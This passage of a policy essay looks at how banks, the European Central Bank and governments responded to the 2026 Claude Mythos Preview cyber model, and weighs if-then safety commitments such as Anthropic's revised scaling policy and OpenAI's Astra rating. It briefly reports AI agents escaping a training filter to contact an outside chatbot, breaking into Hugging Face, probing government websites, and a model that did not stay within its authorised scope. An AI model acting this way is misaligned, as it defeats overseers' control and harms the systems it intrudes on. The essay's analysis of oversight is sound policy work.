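½ × 100 + ½ × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20) − 10 − ½ × 10 = 61,

which beats all three choices in the original example. It works only if the first response leaves the supervisor with enough money, staff and legal freedom to make the second.

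## What happened when Claude Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, some software companies had already been using it for several weeks. Large banks in the euro area had detailed rules on surviving cyber attacks but no access to the model, and many other organisations had neither such rules nor access. The case therefore allows a rough comparison of institutions that engaged early, those that had planned in advance, and those that responded only after they heard the news.

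Outsiders had a little warning, but it was barely usable. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a badly configured website leaked a draft blog post before the launch. In the draft, Anthropic predicted models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". A bank supervisor who read this would have known that trouble was coming, but not which software was at risk or how long the banks had.

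### Who got the model

Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access.

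Partners were to use the model for defence and share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It also committed up to $100 million in credits, or up to $2 million each if split equally among 50 organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

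Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It was trying to use the adaptation window as Toner had recommended, by giving defenders the capability first.

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 organisations, based in more than 15 countries, to the project. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It said the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware industries had been poorly represented before.

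Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. That estimate may have been too long, since Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one browser test two months later. On 6 October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a broader scheme with three tiers of access, which security teams can apply to join.

### What the partners found

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs much of the infrastructure behind websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

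Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox, compared with the 22 that Claude Opus 4.6 found in an earlier version. Epoch AI adds that Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing (simulated attacks on the company's own systems) in under three weeks.

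Mythos Preview found much less in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. It identified one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But the model had less left to find in curl than in a bank's thirty-year-old payment system, because curl is one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it.

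Epoch AI also counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch expected these figures to rise, because organisations often record a vulnerability some time after finding it.

The partners were also spending far more on the search, so the model should not get credit for the whole increase. If they tripled their spending in May, and the number of flaws found rises in proportion to spending, the model would explain only the remaining factor of 1.2, an improvement of about a fifth. If spending rose by half, the model would explain a factor of 2.4. Nobody has published the spending figures that would settle this. A fair test would give an older model the same budget on the same code.

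Some signs suggest that older models could have found many of the same flaws. The security start-up AISLE claims that even small open models recognised several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw is easier when somebody has already picked out the relevant code, so this doesn't show that a small model would have found it unaided.

Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were dangerous. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also found that it could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix. These advantages save staff time, which soon became the main constraint.

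### More flaws than anyone could fix

Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its May figures show how many of the apparently serious flaws got through each stage.

| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was serious | 1,094 |
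| Anthropic told the maintainers about it | 530 |
| Anthropic knew of a patch | 75 |

The last two rows also include some flaws that no person had checked before Anthropic reported them, so the table isn't a strict sequence, but it does show where the work piled up. Some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

Anthropic gave other reasons for the low number of patches, saying that maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before its details become public and that some fix flaws without announcing it. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain in detail.

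The backlog remained after six months. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by early November. Anthropic had marked 217 of them as fixed. Almost 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes dated from after the start of September. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

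In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) had shown 97 patches for 1,596 disclosed flaws of all severities. If Anthropic counted patches the same way throughout, projects fixed about 30 flaws a month over the summer and seven or eight a month in September and October. Patching may have slowed because maintainers were exhausted, or it may only appear to have slowed because Anthropic stopped updating the dashboard carefully.

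The ledger probably undercounts fixes. VulnCheck also found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and a catalogue entry often appears together with a fix. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. If Microsoft or Cisco uses the model to find a flaw in its own software and quietly repairs it, the repair won't appear in the ledger.

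The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of the findings it has checked are real, but VulnCheck notes that curl's maintainers did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. Both figures can be accurate if some reports describe genuine bugs that aren't security problems, though maintainers still have to read those reports.

Companies repairing their own code were much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over 20 times the number of open-source patches on the May dashboard. The flaws may have been easier to fix, and the figure comes from Anthropic, but it suggests that owning the code and having staff to repair it mattered more than having the best model.

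### Banks with and without access

Large American banks had an advantage over European ones. JPMorganChase could search its own systems with Mythos Preview from the start, and Anthropic's May update mentions more than one partner bank. But the only banking result in that update is a fraud case, in which Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a $1.5 million transfer after criminals broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Large banks regularly stop fraudulent transfers without Mythos Preview, so the case is weak evidence of how much safer the bank's software became.

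AISI had tested the model, and the British government drew on its results in a letter of 15 April, eight days after the launch. But six weeks after the launch, the Bank of England was complaining that British banks still had no access. AISI's access let it measure how dangerous the model was, but did not give banks permission to run the model on their own code.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, called bank leaders to a meeting in May. FStech's *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks* reports that the ECB wanted American banks with the model to share their findings with the European banks that Anthropic had left out. The ECB had a natural channel for this because it supervises JPMorgan's euro-area subsidiary. But one bank's findings are most useful to another if both run the same software.

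According to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*, Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, told banks that lack of access was no excuse for inaction or slow patching. He argued that the ECB had been raising these weaknesses with banks for years, that they were all still relevant, and that banks now had to deal with them faster.

Elderson seems right about most of a bank's software. Microsoft had access to Mythos Preview, and a bank can install Microsoft's fixes without having the model itself. Banks without access therefore got part of the benefit through other companies' patches. His argument is weaker for software that a bank wrote itself, because no supplier will send a patch for it, although the bank could have started on that software with models already on sale.

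The patches were also a burden. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Microsoft shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 up to its November release. It had averaged about 100 a month in 2025, but shipped more than 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November. Banks can install many of these in bundles, so their work didn't grow as much as the number of fixes, but they still have to check that each bundle doesn't break anything. A bank that still took three months to do this would always be thousands of fixes behind.

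American banks had better access but less guidance. As of May, no US financial regulator had issued anything comparable to the ECB's demands, according to American Banker's *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*. But some American groups got the guidance through their European subsidiaries. Pape's *ECB tells banks* notes that the euro-area units of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley later faced the same ECB deadline as other banks.

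### What existing rules contributed

The ECB set that deadline on 7 July, when Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, wrote to the banks' chief executives. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October, with named people, resources and dates. She wanted banks to start by speeding up patching, improving their monitoring and checking their suppliers. They could take longer to replace obsolete systems.

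The European Union had adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in 2022. It requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their defences and report incidents. Buch wrote that its requirements remained valid, and the ECB could rely on them without waiting for a new law. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) adds that DORA specifies terms that banks must include in their contracts with technology suppliers, so banks already had a basis for asking suppliers how quickly they could patch.

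These are advantages of planning. Lawmakers didn't have to foresee a particular model, because a bank needs backups and an inventory of its software whatever the attack. Buch also told banks to assume that attackers would get through their outer defences, and suggested exercises simulating very fast attacks, unknown flaws and the failure of a cloud supplier.

The plan's weakness was the follow-up, as with the British pandemic exercises. The ECB ran a cyber-resilience stress test in 2024, but in July 2026 Buch still had to urge banks to deal with open findings from it. Supervisors could have made banks close those findings in 2025 without access to Mythos Preview or a forecast of its arrival.

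The ECB also improvised. Buch postponed the annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 so that the banks' specialists could spend the time on more urgent work. This meant supervisors would get the answers five months later. A supervisor could decide in advance which routine demands to drop in an emergency.

Even with the rules in place, the process was slow compared with the technology. The plans were due almost seven months after Anthropic announced the model, and more than two months after Z.ai made GLM-5.3 available to anyone. The ECB was still assessing them on 9 November, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). Banks had been under pressure to patch faster since May, so many had presumably started before they wrote a plan. Still, a six-month window would be too short for a supervisor that needs seven months to collect plans.

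ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) makes a different complaint, that the ECB had a framework for demanding plans and tests but could not give banks the model. This is fair, although evidence from open-source software suggests that many banks would have struggled to fix the flaws the model found.

In November the ECB published the results of its yearly review of 108 large banks. *EZB* (Bentzien, 2026) reports that 92% had deficiencies in cyber security, managing suppliers or controlling technology risks. Nearly three-quarters received poor supervisory scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026).

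The 92% figure does not by itself show that the rules failed. A bank with one minor gap may count towards it just as a bank with twenty serious ones does, and supervisors who look harder find more deficiencies. We also don't know how many banks would have had deficiencies without DORA. If 99% would have, the law helped a little. But the figure does show that having a resilience law in place is not evidence that banks are resilient.

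The ECB ordered about half as many new corrective measures as in the previous year because it had chosen to focus on the most severe risks. Only 12% of the new measures concerned operational risk, according to Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026). Many banks still had earlier orders to carry out, and another order would not have given them more engineers, which helps explain why this share was so low despite the 92%. For 2027 to 2029, the ECB plans on-site inspections, penetration tests and reviews of AI-driven threats.

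### What governments did

Most governments responded with advice. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement. In July, Buch attached a list of 13 documents to her letter. It included the Five Eyes statement, a joint statement by the Bank of England, the Treasury and Britain's financial conduct regulator, and guidance from Singapore.

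So much advice could appear so quickly partly because little of it was new. Anthropic admitted this about its own recommendations, which included faster patching, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and better logs. Agencies could repeat these without having tried the model. But a hospital with two technicians struggled to find time to follow the advice it already had, and more advice did not help with that.

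The United States also tried to learn about the next model sooner. An order of 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, provided for developers to voluntarily give the government access to models before release. This access can give officials time to warn banks, and it requires no new powers from Congress. But a developer can decline, and officials would then get no early access under the order. The order alone also doesn't help a foreign government, or a bank that wants to use the model.

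The US government also temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had introduced in June. Foreign institutions could do nothing to keep their access, even if they had behaved responsibly.

Universities outside the United States illustrate the risk. If a research group has spent months building experiments around Fable 5 and loses the model halfway through, it can't finish them or check its earlier results. A teaching department that built a course around the model has to rewrite the course. The restriction was temporary, but a student's deadline can fall within it. In this respect, both the group and the department would have been better off if they had engaged less deeply with one model.

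A university can plan for this without knowing what the next model will do. It can list the work that depends on a single supplier, keep an open-weight model ready as a substitute, and run the work on it for a day. The substitute will usually be weaker, but staff will learn from the trial which tasks it can handle.

Banks face the same problem indirectly, through their technology providers. According to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026), the ECB thinks outsourcing to large technology providers can make banks more resilient, since these firms often have privileged access to the best models and know how to use them. But most large providers are based outside the European Union, so a bank that relies on one for its defence may lose some of that defence if another government changes its policy. The ECB wanted banks, technology firms and authorities to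 prepare together, and suggested telling customers to keep enough cash in case an attack hit their bank.

### What attackers had done by December

Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that by November, Google and its security company Mandiant had seen criminals or spies let AI agents carry out whole stages of real intrusions. At least one operation no longer needed a person to turn a newly released patch into a working attack. Elderson had warned banks about this danger in May. Such automation makes a large backlog of uninstalled patches more dangerous.

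Broadcom had access to Mythos Preview as a Glasswing launch partner, but attackers still found a serious flaw in its software first. In November, Google revealed that a suspected Chinese espionage group had been exploiting an unknown flaw in Broadcom's VMware vCenter since at least early September. Companies use vCenter to manage their virtual machines. Broadcom released a fix more than two months after the attacks began. There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI to find the flaw, or that Broadcom had searched that part of the code with the model. Still, a bank would be unwise to assume that a supplier's software is safe because the supplier was in Glasswing.

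Banks had not suffered the catastrophe that some people feared in April. The ECB found that malicious acts caused a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026, and that most of these incidents did little damage. About a fifth of cyber incidents started at outside providers. These figures end just before the wave of disclosures in October and include more than a year before Mythos Preview existed, so they can't show whether attacks increased after April.

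Attackers also exploited only a tiny fraction of all the vulnerabilities found. Hackaday reports that of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026, only about 200 were on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 credited to Anthropic. A bank with too many patches to install can sensibly start with the flaws on the government's list, although a flaw is added only after attackers have used it against someone.

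### What the comparison can show

Comparing break-ins at Glasswing members with break-ins elsewhere would not reliably show the effect of early access, because Anthropic did not choose members at random. It picked organisations whose software mattered to enormous numbers of people, and required the later ones to meet security standards. Such organisations tend to have larger security teams and to attract more attackers, so the comparison could overstate or understate the effect.

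Mosk's study partly addresses this by comparing how firms' disclosures changed after April, but the estimated benefit depended heavily on the comparison group. Along with early access to the model, members got credits, shared tools and a strong reason to hurry, so the study can estimate the effect of the whole package but not of early access alone.

The benefits also spread to organisations outside the project. If Microsoft used Mythos Preview to fix a flaw that criminals would have used against 100 banks, all 100 would be safer, even if only half had the model themselves. Comparing the two halves would show no effect. A comparison of members with outsiders therefore misses the benefits that both groups share.

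Nobody has published a credible count of the attacks that Glasswing prevented. The blocked $1.5 million transfer is one case, and it had nothing to do with a software flaw. In principle,

attacks prevented = flaws fixed × chance that attackers would otherwise have exploited each one × attacks per exploited flaw.

Only the first of these is even partly known. If the partners eventually fix 10,000 flaws, and attackers would have exploited them at the 2026 rate of about 200 in 95,000, the project will have prevented attackers from exploiting about 21 flaws. The real number could be much higher, because these were serious flaws in widely used software and attackers are getting better tools. The developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, say that other researchers have repeatedly rediscovered bugs that AI tools had already found, so attackers can presumably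 do the same. We also can't tell from this estimate how many attacks the fixes would prevent, because one flaw might lead to no attacks and another to thousands.

Still, the comparison supports some narrower conclusions. Organisations that got the model and the money to use it soon found far more flaws. Those that owned their code and had engineers available could fix the flaws, while many volunteer projects could not. The ECB did not have the model, but it could still order banks to do useful work because it had rules to rely on. Even so, most of the banks entered the emergency with weaknesses that those rules were supposed to prevent.

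Anthropic could have gathered better evidence when it added 150 organisations in June. It could have chosen some of the less urgent ones by lottery and admitted the rest two months later. Researchers could then have compared how many known flaws remained open in each group in August. A delay would have been hard to justify for a power grid, but Anthropic was already making many organisations wait, and a lottery would at least have produced evidence for next time.

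## Can actions agreed in advance be tied to what testing finds?

The European Central Bank asked banks for action plans three months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It could have moved sooner if it had decided in 2025 what to demand as soon as tests revealed such a model. This would have been an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure once a model crosses a stated threshold.

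If-then commitments combine advance planning with early engagement, because an institution agrees on its response in advance and uses test results to determine when to act. An institution that only tests models still has to argue about what to do after an alarming result, while one that only plans may not notice when its plan should take effect.

### How to write one

A bank supervisor would have to settle five things:

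1. *A threshold.* The banks' present defences would no longer be enough if a model could reliably carry out an attack that takes a human expert 20 hours.
2. *A test.* Every three months, staff try the newest models on a copy of banking software, using attacks of different lengths.
3. *A margin for error.* The supervisor acts before models reach the threshold, because tests miss things and banks need time to respond.
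4. *A measure.* Every bank must repair or disconnect its most exposed systems within six months.
5. *Authority.* A named official must give the order, a deputy can give it if the official is away, and lawyers have checked that it is legal.

The margin is easy to underestimate. A model might score just below the trigger in one test, and its successors can improve until the next test and then throughout the repairs. The supervisor should therefore act at

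trigger = threshold ÷ 2^((time between tests + lead time) ÷ doubling time).

If the length of attack that models can handle doubles every four months, it grows almost fivefold in the nine months that the tests and repairs can take. A supervisor worried about 20-hour attacks would therefore have to give the order when models can handle attacks of about four hours.

A test also has to include enough attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, but thirty in a row only about 4% of the time.

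A supervisor needs a larger margin than an AI developer, because a developer can stop training its model while it prepares the safeguards, but a supervisor can't stop other people's models from improving.

### Where the idea came from

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The idea appealed partly because people who disagreed about AI could accept the same promise. Those who thought danger was near expected it to bring in safeguards soon, while sceptics expected it to require little more than testing.

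Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it could coach a non-specialist with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, giving them a substantial chance of releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%. The developer would have to make sure that determined users couldn't get this help from the model and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't do both should not release the model or even store it.

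Nobody can directly test whether a model could help someone carry out a biological attack, because the experiment would involve making and releasing a weapon. Researchers could ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive, so most developers used simpler tests, such as questions about biology. A low score on these is good evidence that a model can't replace an expert adviser, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it can, since answering questions is easier than guiding somebody through months of laboratory work.

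### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

This gap between easy tests and real danger contributed to the most important retreat from an if-then commitment so far. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy promised to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version without that promise. Firstpost reports that the company confirmed the change and attributed it to stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

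Anthropic (2026) did not name any one test or incident as the cause. It wrote that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

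Anthropic applied stricter safeguards in May 2025 despite this kind of doubt, and found the burden reasonable. But because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. It also concluded that no company could implement some of the safeguards for later models on its own. RAND had judged the highest level of protection against model theft "currently not possible".

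Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will publish safety goals, grade its own progress towards them, and report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Some stronger commitments apply only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

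Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

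That defence may be accurate about the text, but it does little to help anyone who relied on the promise. A government that expected Anthropic to stop at a certain point lost that protection in a day and had no say in the change. Anthropic then issued three more versions of the policy by 26 May, so even a careful reader could easily have been working from an old one.

Anthropic says the policy still led it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons. Six weeks after dropping the pledge to pause, the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public. A company can therefore show restraint without having promised to pause, but outsiders can't count on that restraint when they make plans.

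### What made OpenAI act on Astra

OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026 are a better test of whether a written threshold can lead to action. Its Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines this level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

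On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded this the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert judgment. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, reports that OpenAI responded by testing its safeguards harder and tightening its internal handling of the model.

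This is close to how an if-then commitment should work. OpenAI tested the model against a written threshold and left a margin for error by acting before it was sure. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. AISI's Zero Energy result in December gave some independent support for the rating.

The rating led to a milder measure than it once would have. When Karnofsky described OpenAI's framework in 2024, a Critical score meant pausing further development. By September 2026, OpenAI described the consequence as stronger safeguards during development and before release. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the older rule scored models after safeguards were applied, so good enough safeguards could have brought Astra below Critical. But a bank supervisor who remembered only the word "Critical" might have expected OpenAI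 to pause development, and OpenAI released the model 27 days after its first warning.

OpenAI did restrict that release by limiting access to the most powerful hacking tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes stronger protections against harmful actions by the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards could mistake legitimate work for an attack and then slow or stop a task, even one unrelated to security.

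On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for greater urgency, the evidence from testing Astra and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tarre reports that Astra was not involved in that incident, so the test result and the break-in were separate warnings, and there is no way to tell whether either alone would have led to the pause.

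OpenAI's September pause followed an incident it had not planned for. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, an agent's behaviour prompted the pause, rather than a test score.

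OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This resembles an if-then commitment, but an outsider can't check whether a company is confident.

Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This decision did come from testing, but the problem was how the model tended to behave, not the capabilities that the Critical threshold concerns.

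| Action in 2026 | Written threshold | Test result | Unplanned incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | No, it rewrote the rule | Ambiguous tests were one reason | No |
| OpenAI tightens its controls on Astra (August) | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | In part | In part | In part |
| OpenAI rates Astra Critical and restricts its release (September) | Yes | Yes | No |
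| OpenAI pauses training again (September) | None reported | None reported | Yes |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | None reported | Yes | None reported |

OpenAI's written threshold worked for the danger it described but did not cover agents doing things nobody had asked them to do. An institution can fill part of this gap by setting triggers for incidents as well as test scores. Xavier suggests that public bodies make tighter access, independent review or suspension automatic when certain abilities, incidents or signs of misuse appear. For example, a bank supervisor could decide in advance that if any developer's agent breaks into an outside network, banks must check within a week what their own agents can reach.

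### Four weaknesses

People can disagree about whether a model has crossed even a clear threshold. Mengesha and colleagues compare this with climate negotiations, where disagreement over thresholds has blocked joint action. People can also change their minds about a threshold once a model reaches it. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that somebody writing in 2020 might have called for a pause as soon as AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. AI has since shown such behaviour, and developers have not paused. But "looks like deceptive behaviour" is too vague for a trigger, since people could have disputed whether a chatbot's first false answer met it.

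One remedy is to decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI in effect did this when it acted because it could not rule out the Critical level. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) likewise suggest in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that regulators may need to act on interim results from *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a system do harm. They reason that the drawbacks of acting early usually add up, while the damage from delay can multiply if the harm spreads.

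Suppose precautions cost the banks £1 million a week, and an attack would start at one bank and double its reach every week. Starting the precautions four weeks late saves £4 million, but by then the attack has reached 16 banks. This reasoning doesn't apply to a faulty chatbot at a single bank, where a supervisor can wait for the full results. It also doesn't justify drastic measures whenever there is doubt, because, as Karnofsky admits, testers will probably never be able to completely rule out a dangerous ability in a model. Any measure that starts under uncertainty should therefore be tolerable if the alarm proves false.

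Tests also stop being useful once every new model gets full marks, because the scores no longer show which models are dangerous. Anthropic found this in biology. A supervisor can plan for this in the commitment by treating models as if they had crossed the threshold until somebody builds a harder test. Testers would then have a strong reason to start on the harder test early, and they can do some of the slow work before a dangerous model exists. For example, Karnofsky describes experiments in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI and advises beginners. These show which steps beginners find hardest, and testers can turn those steps into quicker tests.

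Competition is harder to deal with. Karnofsky foresaw in 2024 that developers might want an escape clause that let them drop a commitment if a less careful rival was about to overtake them. Such a clause is more honest than a promise the company would break under pressure. But if each developer will stop only after the others do, all of them may continue even though they would prefer that everyone stop. Only an agreement or a law that binds them all would solve this.

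So far, outsiders have had little power to enforce the commitments. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers publish quite different thresholds and that nobody else can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own rules, interpreted the results and chose the response. Karnofsky hoped that outside audits would come before regulation, and that governments could begin turning well-tested commitments into regulation after about two years, around September 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic still said that the science of evaluation could not give conclusive answers.

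Some of these problems are smaller for a bank supervisor than for an AI company. The supervisor isn't competing with other supervisors to sell a product, and it can order banks to comply. It can also publish its thresholds and let an auditor check whether it followed them. Its commitment would still depend on timely access to new models, or on hearing from somebody who has that access.

Karnofsky designed if-then commitments mainly for a small number of preventable catastrophes. They would do less against harm that builds up over thousands of minor incidents, such as a slow rise in fraud, because no single result shows when to act.

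### Building capacity instead of fixing triggers

Some people would rather leave the response open and improve the government's ability to choose one. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while they build up the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well later. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

- AI as important as the industrial revolution could plausibly arrive within ten years.
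- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- Its military uses mean that governments will have to oversee it in some way.
- Building the capacity to do so takes years.

Winter and Bullock distrust detailed rules made in advance because governments have been poor at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, the United States passed a law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, which covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The bill was meant for the most capable models but would have missed this one. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set such thresholds because it can update them faster than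 a legislature can.

Their other proposals include confidential reports to government, outside audits, whistleblower protection, better security against model theft, and a reserve of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. They also list if-then rules as one way to keep regulation flexible, so they don't reject triggers altogether.

Watney has similar priorities and a similar doubt about triggers, since he finds it surprisingly hard to know which technical limits would be worth enforcing today. He proposes fully funding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and creating a body to investigate AI accidents and near misses, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for transport. He also proposes a reserve of technical talent, with quick security clearances and a way for engineers to move from AI companies into government and back. He suggests giving two or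 three organisations the same task so that each can try a different approach. New institutions could start outside government and join it later if necessary.

Winter and Bullock want governments to be ready to regulate when the need becomes clear, but Anthropic's experience in biology suggests that it may not become clear in time. Winter and Bullock also chose not to recommend broader emergency powers, because governments could abuse them. They cite the dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract. Under their recommendations, a government could know that a model is dangerous and have no legal way to delay it. A law that ties a specific measure to a specific trigger might be a reasonable compromise, since it would give officials less room for abuse than a general emergency power.

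### The cost if no jump comes

An if-then commitment costs little if no model ever reaches the threshold, because the institution pays mainly for the tests. But developers also have to prepare the safeguards before they need them, and Anthropic, for example, had to hire many more people to be ready for its stricter level. False alarms are a greater burden because they can interrupt users, as happened with Astra.

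The reporting that Winter and Bullock favour would also take companies little work. They estimate that a rule the US government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. That estimate leaves out the work of producing the information, but the developers were already doing most of that for themselves.

Watney puts the cost of the testing centre at about $84 million a year. Suppose a major AI-enabled attack would cost the country $50 billion and the centre's work would reduce the damage by a tenth. The centre would then pay for itself if the chance of such an attack were above about 1.7% a year. Watney compares this kind of spending to buying a fire extinguisher for a house you don't expect to burn down. The centre would be useful even without a sudden jump in AI capability, because government departments need to know how well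 ordinary AI products work.

Drafting legislation before it is needed costs even less, because it mostly takes the time of a few lawyers and policy specialists. Drafts go out of date, as the cost limit in SB 1047 did, so somebody has to revise them every year or so. An outdated draft could be worse than none if legislators pass it in a hurry.

Winter and Bullock accept that most of their measures would be redundant if AI stopped improving, but they think governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on them, because even a 5% chance of helping with such an important transition would justify the cost. This argument is too broad, since it would support almost any programme with a small chance of helping, including programmes that work against each other. Staffing is also a constraint, because the engineers a government hires for one such programme can't work on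 another. Standing staff were also the most expensive choice in the bank supervisor's worked example when no attack came.

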